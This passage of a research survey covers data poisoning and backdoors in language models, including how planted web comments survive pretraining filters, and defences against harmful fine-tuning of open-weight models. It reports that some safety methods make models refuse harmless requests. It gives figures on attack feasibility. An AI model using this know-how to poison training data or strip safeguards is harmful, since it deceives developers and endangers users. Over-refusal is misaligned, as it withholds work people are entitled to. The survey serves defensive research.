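- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.
- **Matching pennies:** both players choose heads or tails. The shaper wins 1 from the learner if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.
- **Chicken:** two players who swerve get 2 each, and two who drive straight lose 5 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.
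- **Stag hunt:** hunting a stag together pays 4 each, and hunting hares pays 1 each. If only one player hunts a stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.
- **Modified prisoner's dilemma:** the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 when both cooperate.

The table shows average payoffs per round after training. The Stackelberg values follow from the payoffs above, assuming the shaper announces a fixed probability for each move.

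| Game | Shaper's Stackelberg value | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. Extra information doesn't explain the result, since both players still ended up with 1.00 when the researchers gave a naive learner a running count of outcomes within each game.

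In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper got no more than it could have got by committing in advance. It did better than that in matching pennies and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which is more surprising. Each player has only two options in these games, and Deng and colleagues' theorem implies that no-regret learners can't be exploited this way in such games. The naive learner evidently wasn't a no-regret learner. In matching pennies it lost almost every round, though it could have roughly broken even by always choosing heads, because the shaper's two winning outcomes came up equally often.

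The experiment used one small model, single-word moves and very simple games, so it provides little evidence about how larger models would fare, especially if they could negotiate. But it shows that an agent can exploit another agent's training just by playing, without any access to that training.

A no-regret learner would have avoided the loss in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player does in a given round, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, so the learner ends up defecting and gets at least about 1 per round instead of 0.10. But it would defect in the modified game for the same reason. The shaper would then have no reason to cooperate, and the learner would get about 1 instead of 2.86. How exploitable these players are, and how much they give up to be protected, depends on their learning rule as well as on the fact that they learn.

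## Language models trained on web text, and how much bad data it takes

The bidders in the last section learned from a few opponents, any of whom could shape much of what they saw. A language model is first trained on text by millions of people, so even a prolific attacker writes only a tiny share of it. Newer experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can still be enough for an attack, and that the number hardly grows with the dataset. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the attacker's share of the data, which implied that larger datasets would require more planted text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), for example, would have to plant 260 million of them.

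### Who writes the training data

Developers collect most pretraining text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Outsiders can get text into the archive by publishing their own pages, editing Wikipedia, or commenting on other people's pages.

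The quality of this text has at least four parts, and an ordinary filter can detect little of any of them.

| Part of data quality | What it means | What an ordinary filter can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The statements are true | Almost nothing, if a false statement is well written |
| Provenance | The developer knows where the text came from and who wrote it | The page's address, but not who wrote each part of the page |
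| Coverage | There is enough text about rare subjects | Nothing, and a strict filter can make coverage worse |
| Freedom from planted material | Nobody put the text there to change the model | Clumsy attempts, such as heavy repetition |

Dolma 3's filters, for example, check web addresses against blocklists and check each page's length, symbols and repetition. They then keep pages that are probably in English and that score well with a quality classifier. Developers usually train such classifiers on rough substitutes for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of medical language in open training data, notes that typical web filters remove profanity and hate speech, but that methods for finding subtle, disputed medical claims have not been studied enough.

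The four parts don't always occur together. A false statement may be an honest mistake, and planted text may be accurate, like the messages that poisoned SpamBayes, which really were spam.

### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a model. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, looked for comment sections, and replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, not on the real websites. Then they put the copies through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters.

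About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion from web page to plain text. The rule-based filters then kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of the remainder, which makes 5.5 per cent overall. The chance that a comment attack on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is therefore about

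$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 per cent. That sounds low, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents.

The filters removed most pages, with or without planted text. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between that rate and the rate for pages with planted text. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either.

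Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but an attacker can't use ads to get text into Common Crawl. It saves each page before the ads load, though nobody designed it that way as a defence.

The estimate for comments may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. It also applies to one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use different ones.

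### Success with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of training data an attacker controls matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

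The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. To see whether a model had learned it, the researchers measured the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so it is low for fluent writing and high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's, or about one token in 620,000. The backdoor also began to work at a similar point in training in every model.

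Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with between 0.1 and 5 per cent planted examples. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The model needed more examples when they were crowded into the same batches, perhaps because its weights change only once per batch, so crowding gives it fewer separate chances to learn.

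The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of planted examples worked. The result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard language tests as models fine-tuned without planted examples.

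Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the planted examples had been spread out during earlier training, and the researchers couldn't explain the pattern. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

These experiments fall well short of demonstrating a working attack. Producing gibberish or German is a simple behavior to learn, and a more complicated one, such as an AI agent misbehaving in one particular situation, might take more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also didn't give their pretrained models the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so they didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive it.

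Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments Graf and colleagues planted averaged fewer than 40 words. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the dataset, which they consider feasible with automated posting. If the amount of planted text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker might need about thirty times as many comments.

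### Why extra clean text doesn't dilute the lesson

Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and this might cancel out the diluting effect of the extra clean text they train on. That could explain why the number stays constant.

The experiments give this explanation little support. When Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and varied only the amount of clean text, by a factor of four, the attack worked about equally well. Varying it a hundredfold in fine-tuning gave much the same result. If clean text barely weakens the attack, faster learning has little to offset. Larger models, if they learn better, should also have needed fewer poisoned documents, yet even the 13-billion-parameter model failed to learn the attack from 100. But the test was too coarse to distinguish a large model that needed 120 documents from a small one that needed 240.

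SpamBayes suggests a simpler explanation. An attacker could easily change a rare word's score because most of the messages containing that word came from the attacker. A trigger phrase is an extreme case of a rare word. If it appears nowhere in the clean text, the planted documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, whether the dataset has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

If that is the whole story, planting an opinion about a well-known subject should be harder, because a larger dataset contains more honest text about it. Graf and colleagues' experiments on trained models can test this. They taught models to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, without a trigger phrase. They measured how often a model rated a statement favouring the attacker's choice as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without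 planted text did so a little over half the time.

The models had from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Multiplying the planted share by the total number of training tokens gives the number of planted tokens, which lets us compare models of different sizes that saw similar numbers of planted tokens.

| Model's parameters | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift towards the attacker's choice, in percentage points |
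|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The 709-million-parameter model read eleven times as much text as the smaller one, but similar amounts of planted text shifted both by similar amounts. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 planted tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. So there may be some dilution of the planted text, but far less than if only its share of the training text mattered, possibly because the web contains plenty about Citroen and Renault but few direct answers to which is better.

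### Do larger models pick up bad lessons more easily?

Two older studies found that larger models are often easier to poison, at least in fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model on data that included 100 planted examples, which taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On 13 tasks that weren't in the training data, the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters both mislabelled nearly all the negative texts. The version with 770 million parameters mislabelled less than half as many as the 3-billion version.

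The false lesson spread to new tasks because these models are good at applying what they learn in one task to another. However, the largest model was less affected by a different attack, in which the planted examples taught models to give useless answers to any question that mentioned the trigger. Average scores fell by 37 points in the smallest model and 25 in the largest.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were harmful. Larger models learned more quickly to answer dangerous requests and to speak badly of a particular politician. They also seemed to learn more quickly a backdoor that put security holes into computer code, but that difference could have been due to chance.

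In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less from the harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be a side effect of distillation, in which a model trains on a larger model's outputs. Or the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually easy to poison, since it learned more of the bad behaviour than other models of its size.

All the models in this study saw the same number of harmful examples, so the general trend fits the idea that better learners need fewer of them. Bowen and colleagues mention another possibility, that safety training is easier to undo in larger models.

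In more recent work, Graf and colleagues followed pretraining with instruction training on data with nothing planted in it. The table shows the models' shift towards the attacker's choice before and after the instruction training, when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was planted.

| Model's parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
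| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Larger models may also learn more from the clean instruction data. If so, the same ability to learn that made them susceptible to the bad data also helped to undo its effect. But the final test used a chat format, so the effect may remain in the weights and show up in other kinds of text.

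All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not apply to backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work in which backdoors were more likely to survive later training in larger models, although the researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Later training may have trouble correcting a backdoor because the trigger never appears during that training, whereas a preference between two brands can affect ordinary answers.

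Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, look at a different kind of damage, the general loss of quality when part of the training text is corrupted. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on ordinary text. If ε is the corrupted share of the training data, the relative increase was roughly

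$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent *a* that wasn't a whole number. Both *C* and *a* were higher in larger models. A higher *C* means more damage when a lot of the text is bad, but a higher *a* means that the damage falls faster as the bad text becomes rarer. Larger models could therefore be worse off at high poison rates and better off at very low ones. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than studies of backdoors do, so their measurements say little about an attacker with 250 documents.

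### False medical text that standard tests miss

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Corrupting 0.001 per cent of the data, or just one token in 100,000, was enough to significantly raise the risk of medical harm from the model's answers, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the lead researchers work. That is about six times the share that Souly and colleagues planted for their largest model.

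Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models nevertheless did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by its benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one. A benchmark can miss a narrowly targeted attack, as the old mail in the SpamBayes defence can.

Backdoors are even harder to spot this way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless it includes the trigger. Wan and colleagues taught a model to give useless answers when it saw a trigger. Without the trigger, it scored 47.4 on unfamiliar tasks, slightly above the clean model's 46.2.

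More specific tests can do better. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* (2025), another report on the medical study, says that an alternative to the existing benchmarks could catch around 90% of the harmful content. But a check that compares a model's answers with accepted facts would need regular updates as medical knowledge changes, or it would start to flag correct new findings as errors.

### Defences and what they cost

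Checking where text came from is the most direct defence, since the four parts of data quality are hard to judge from the text itself. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Websites could also require logins and limit how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues don't test how well these proposals work. Some would also make a model miss useful information. People may report a software bug in a comment long before anyone writes an article about it, so a model trained without comments could learn about the bug later or not at all.

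The source of data and models matters after pretraining too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. A company that downloads a dataset or checkpoint to build its own agent relies on whoever made it. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so checking their sources is more practical, but Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply the data and that an attacker might get a job with one. Attackers can also introduce bad data through users' ratings.

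Having another model rewrite the training text offers partial protection. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and planted instructions to repeat a phrase, but about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. This is expected, because a good rewriter should preserve a sentence's meaning whether or not the sentence is true. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested but do much less against false medical claims.

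Evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data removes what a model learned from bad data. Such training slowly weakened the German backdoor and removed most of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models. But Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the training has worked.

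Wan and colleagues measured the drawbacks of three other defences for their 3-billion-parameter model. One removes the examples that the model predicts worst, because planted examples with wrong labels tend to be hard to predict. The other two limit how much the model learns, either by stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten or by cutting the learning rate to a tenth.

| Defence | Negative James Bond texts mislabelled | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
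|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | None |
| Removing the 6.3% of examples that were hardest to predict | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stopping after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Learning at a tenth of the speed | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping training early works because the model learns the ordinary tasks faster than it learns what the attacker planted. But stopping early also lowers accuracy, and the defender has to accept that loss even when there is no attack, because nobody knows in advance whether there is one.

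How well the filter works depends heavily on how long the model used for filtering has been fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, removing half of the planted examples would have meant discarding 22.4 per cent of the training data. After two passes through the data, it meant discarding only 6.3 per cent. After six passes, the figure rose to 53.2 per cent, because the model had learned the planted examples and they were no longer hard to predict.

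Even with good timing, a filter like this also discards honest text that the model finds surprising, which may be the text it could learn most from. (Some developers filter out dangerous knowledge on purpose, to make a model harder to retrain for harmful uses.) Halder and colleagues' theory describes this trade-off mathematically. Suppose that a learner limits the influence of any example to some level τ. A low limit loses part of what rare, extreme but honest examples could teach, and this error is proportional to τ^(−β). A high limit gives planted examples more influence, which causes an error proportional to ετ^γ. (The positive numbers β and γ depend on the data and the attack.) Up to a constant, the best limit is the one that makes the two errors equal:

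$$\tau^{-\beta} = \varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Each error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage grows with the square of the error, so

$$\text{damage} \propto \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

If rare examples taught the learner almost nothing, β would be very large and the exponent close to 2. Removing 99 per cent of the poison would then cut the damage by a factor of nearly 10,000. The more the learner depends on rare examples, the lower the exponent and the less it gains from removing most of the poison.

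Halder and colleagues worked out the exponents exactly for a simple linear model in which the chance of an example being larger than *u* falls as *u*^(−*q*). With *q* = 3, removing 99 per cent of the poison has these effects:

| Situation | Exponent | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Rare examples don't matter | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Rare examples matter, and data is plentiful | 4/3 | About 460 times |
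| Rare examples matter, and data grows only in proportion to the number of parameters | 3/5 | About 16 times |

This may explain why the exponents in the language-model experiments weren't whole numbers, but the link between the linear model and a real language model is a hypothesis with some numerical support.

This trade-off is probably worst for languages with little text on the web. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily saturate the available text in such a language. Developers who train models on it therefore have more reason to filter strictly, but little legitimate text to spare.

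## Downloadable models that anyone can retrain

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can download them and fine-tune the model on whatever data they like. Changing a model this way is much easier than poisoning its pretraining text, which requires an attacker to plant documents and hope that a developer collects them.

This is a large part of its appeal. A hospital could fine-tune such a model on its own records without sending them to an AI company. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also credit open weights with making research more widespread and power less centralised. Fine-tuning is cheap because pretraining has already done most of the work. The published weights are usually close to ones that would do well on a new task, so the model needs few further training steps. (A step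 is one update of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.)

The same applies to tasks that the developer trained the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If safety training is such a wrapper, the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little more training can make it accessible again.

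A company that keeps its weights private can also correct its mistakes. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

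Retraining a downloaded copy changes only that copy, so the harm comes from what the altered copy helps someone do. To be robust, the model would have to withstand retraining by the person who owns the computer it runs on.

### Safeguards lost on purpose and by accident

People remove a model's safeguards either deliberately, by training it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, or accidentally, while teaching it something harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it for one of three ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

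| Fine-tuning task | Harmless examples only | One example in ten harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Solving maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Judging film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Writing computer code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

A user who retrained the model only to improve its maths would have removed most of its safeguards. Adding harmful examples made that model somewhat less safe, and the one trained on film reviews much more so. Alssum and colleagues see the accidental loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites an earlier skill, in this case safety.

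The loss isn't inevitable. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of model gave harmful answers only 2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless maths examples. Alssum and colleagues used 5,000 maths examples and different safety training and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

People who lose safeguards by accident will probably welcome a remedy, but a defence that works well for them may do little against attackers, who will look for a way round it.

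### Four conditions for immunity

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a model would need in order to withstand harmful training after its release. They assume an attacker who can change anything about the model but can't afford to train a new one from scratch. They call a model "immunized" if it meets these conditions:

- **Resistance.** Harmful training doesn't push the model past a limit on harmfulness that the defender has chosen. Strong resistance means that no amount of training does so. Weak resistance means that it takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
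- **Stability.** The model does about as well on harmless tasks as it did before the defence.
- **Generalization.** The defence also works against harmful examples that the defender didn't have. These might be new examples of the same kind of harm or, in a harder test, of a different kind.
- **Trainability.** The model can still learn harmless tasks, and at about the normal speed.

Trainability can be written as a limit on delay. If the original model needs *t* steps to reach a certain score on a harmless task, and the immunized model needs *t*\*, then

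$$|t^* - t| \leq \epsilon$$

for some small ε. Together with resistance, this states exactly what it would mean to escape the trade-off between adaptability and robustness. The number of steps would rise sharply for harmful lessons and stay the same for all others.

The paper treats trainability as optional, because a model that can't learn anything new is still protected. For example, it suggests that cryptography could provide strong resistance by preventing anyone from changing the weights without authorisation, but that would remove much of the reason for publishing them. The paper also predicts that people with no bad intentions will want to undo a defence that blocks harmless training.

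So far, even weak resistance has been hard to achieve. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at best. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for such defences, found that current methods applied before release mostly fail under systematic testing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that attackers can get around some of these defences without fine-tuning.

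### Making harmful lessons slow to learn

One way to immunize a model against harmful training is to slow that training by changing how the model's error varies with its weights. Training lowers the error by adjusting the weights in steps, like walking downhill into a valley. In a round valley, a single step of the right length can reach the bottom, but in a long, narrow one, the steps have to be short to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so progress along the gently sloping floor is slow.

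The condition number κ measures how stretched the valley is. It is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the gentlest, so a round bowl has a κ of 1. For a valley with a single lowest point and a standard choice of step length, the distance to the best weights after *t* steps satisfies

$$\text{distance}_t^2 \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \text{distance}_0^2$$

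*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this to design a defence meant to make κ high for harmful data and low for harmless data. The analysis covers an attacker who trains only a final layer, which adds up the features that the rest of the model computes.

Suppose a model computes two unrelated features. The curvature along each feature is proportional to its mean square. In the harmless data, the mean square is 4 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and in the harmful data these values are swapped. Before publishing the model, the developer halves the first feature, which divides its mean square by four.

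| Data | Average squares | κ | Steps to halve the slowest-shrinking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, before the change | 4 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmful, before the change | 1 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless, after the change | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, after the change | 0.25 and 4 | 16 | 11 |

The harmful task now takes almost four times as long to learn, and the harmless task is actually quicker.

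This works only because the two sets of data vary in different ways. If the averages had been 4 and 1 in both, any rescaling would have changed both condition numbers equally. Zheng and colleagues show that, in general, no set of features can make one task slow and the other fast when the main directions of variation in the harmful and harmless data match perfectly. The data may come close to matching in a subject with both good and bad uses, such as the study of viruses. The theory covers only linear models, but in tests the method also worked on two kinds of image-recognition network.

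*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied steep curvature to language models. The method greatly amplifies part of what one layer does and adds another layer that cancels the change. The model gives the same answers as before, but further training has to take such tiny steps that it makes almost no progress. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds.

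However, the method slows all training, harmless or not, which makes the model harder to adapt. The paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defences, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of defence against accidental misuse, and say that stopping determined attackers will require methods that do more than slow training.

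Nguyen and colleagues found another weakness in the curvature approach. The formula above gives the slowest possible progress, and real training may be much faster. In the example, κ is 16 for the harmful data after the change, but if the model's only mistake concerns the second feature, which has the steep curvature, a single step corrects it.

They proved that the speed of harmful training depends on how steep the slope is, as well as how stretched the valley is. Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the published model on a plateau, where a small step of harmful training hardly lowers the error. To test the two parts, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 800 maths problems and 200 harmful examples.

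| Defence | Harmful answers afterwards | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With curvature | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| With a plateau | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| With both | 3.7% | 15.4% |

Curvature alone had little effect on harmful answers, while the plateau more than halved them. The defended models also learned more maths, so in this test protection against the harmful examples did not impair harmless learning.

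That test simulates a company that fine-tunes models for customers, some of whom slip in harmful examples. An attacker who has the weights can train on only harmful examples, and for longer. The next table shows the share of harmful answers after such training for BECON and two earlier defences.

| Passes through the harmful data | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 42.6% |
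| 10 | 3.4% | 16.3% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

After 100 passes, the developer's choice of defence makes little difference. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, which makes it a case of weak resistance. They also warn that it may work less well against kinds of harm that differ from the examples used to build the defence.

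After fine-tuning on harmless data, the open-weight version scored 93.5 per cent on film reviews, against 93.9 for an ordinary model. It did better on sorting news stories (88.5 against 84.1) and worse on maths (16.0 against 18.2). Some general abilities suffered before any fine-tuning, with accuracy on a set of school science questions falling from 76.3 to 71.7 per cent. These final scores are encouraging for trainability but don't quite measure it, because the condition is about how many steps the model needs to reach them.

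### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning easily recovers knowledge that safety training has hidden, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology related to dangerous pathogens, using a public test of relatively harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind.

Their main filter removed any pretraining document that contained at least two words from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters.

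The filtered models knew much less about the target subject. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as defences applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly disabled another defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text.

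The researchers themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would presumably take rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

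Filtering probably works here because detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents. The same dependence on a few documents makes it easy to plant a backdoor, but here it helps the developer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering won't work as well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Studies support this, finding that some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

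The researchers also tried to mislead the models by training them on false biology documents. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some of the answers.

Filtered models can still learn from text in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered questions about the filtered subject well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from in-context learning by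 giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering does make a model less adaptable, though only narrowly. A vaccine researcher who fine-tuned a filtered model on papers about viruses would probably meet the same resistance as an attacker, because both would be teaching it much the same material. The filters were also designed to remove too much rather than too little, so they removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

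### Keeping safeguards while customising a model

Many companies fine-tune models on their own servers for customers who upload examples. The company controls the training procedure but not the customer's data, so it can use methods that an attacker with downloaded weights would simply leave out. Alssum and colleagues borrowed several from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones:

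- **Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. It is a more selective version of the penalty on movement that Hu and Duan studied.
- **Learning without forgetting** compares the model's internal response to each of the customer's examples with the original safe model's response, and penalises the difference.
- **A-GEM** checks each update against stored safety examples and removes the part that would make the model less safe.
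- **Dark experience replay** stores harmful requests together with the safe model's raw output scores, and trains the customised model to keep reproducing those scores.

The table compares them with ordinary fine-tuning and with Lisa, an existing method for preserving safety. The task is maths again, first with harmless data and then with one harmful example in ten. The last column shows how often the model trained on the mixed data refused requests that only looked harmful. A dash means the paper gives no result.

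| Method | Unsafe answers, harmless data | Maths score | Unsafe answers, mixed data | Maths score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
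| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |

Dark experience replay nearly eliminated the accidental loss of safety, but lowered the maths score by 2.8 points. It needed only 250 stored safety examples for 5,000 maths problems, and with 50 it still kept unsafe answers to 3.5 per cent on the mixed data. But the retrained model also refused about one in seven harmless requests, an availability failure that a company looking only at safety and maths scores would have missed.

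Models trained with learning without forgetting rarely refused harmless requests, but the method stopped working when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. When one example in five was harmful, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent. Dark experience replay kept that share below 5 per cent even when three in ten were harmful. A-GEM did well on harmless data but much worse on mixed data, probably because harmful examples contradict the safety examples it is designed to protect.

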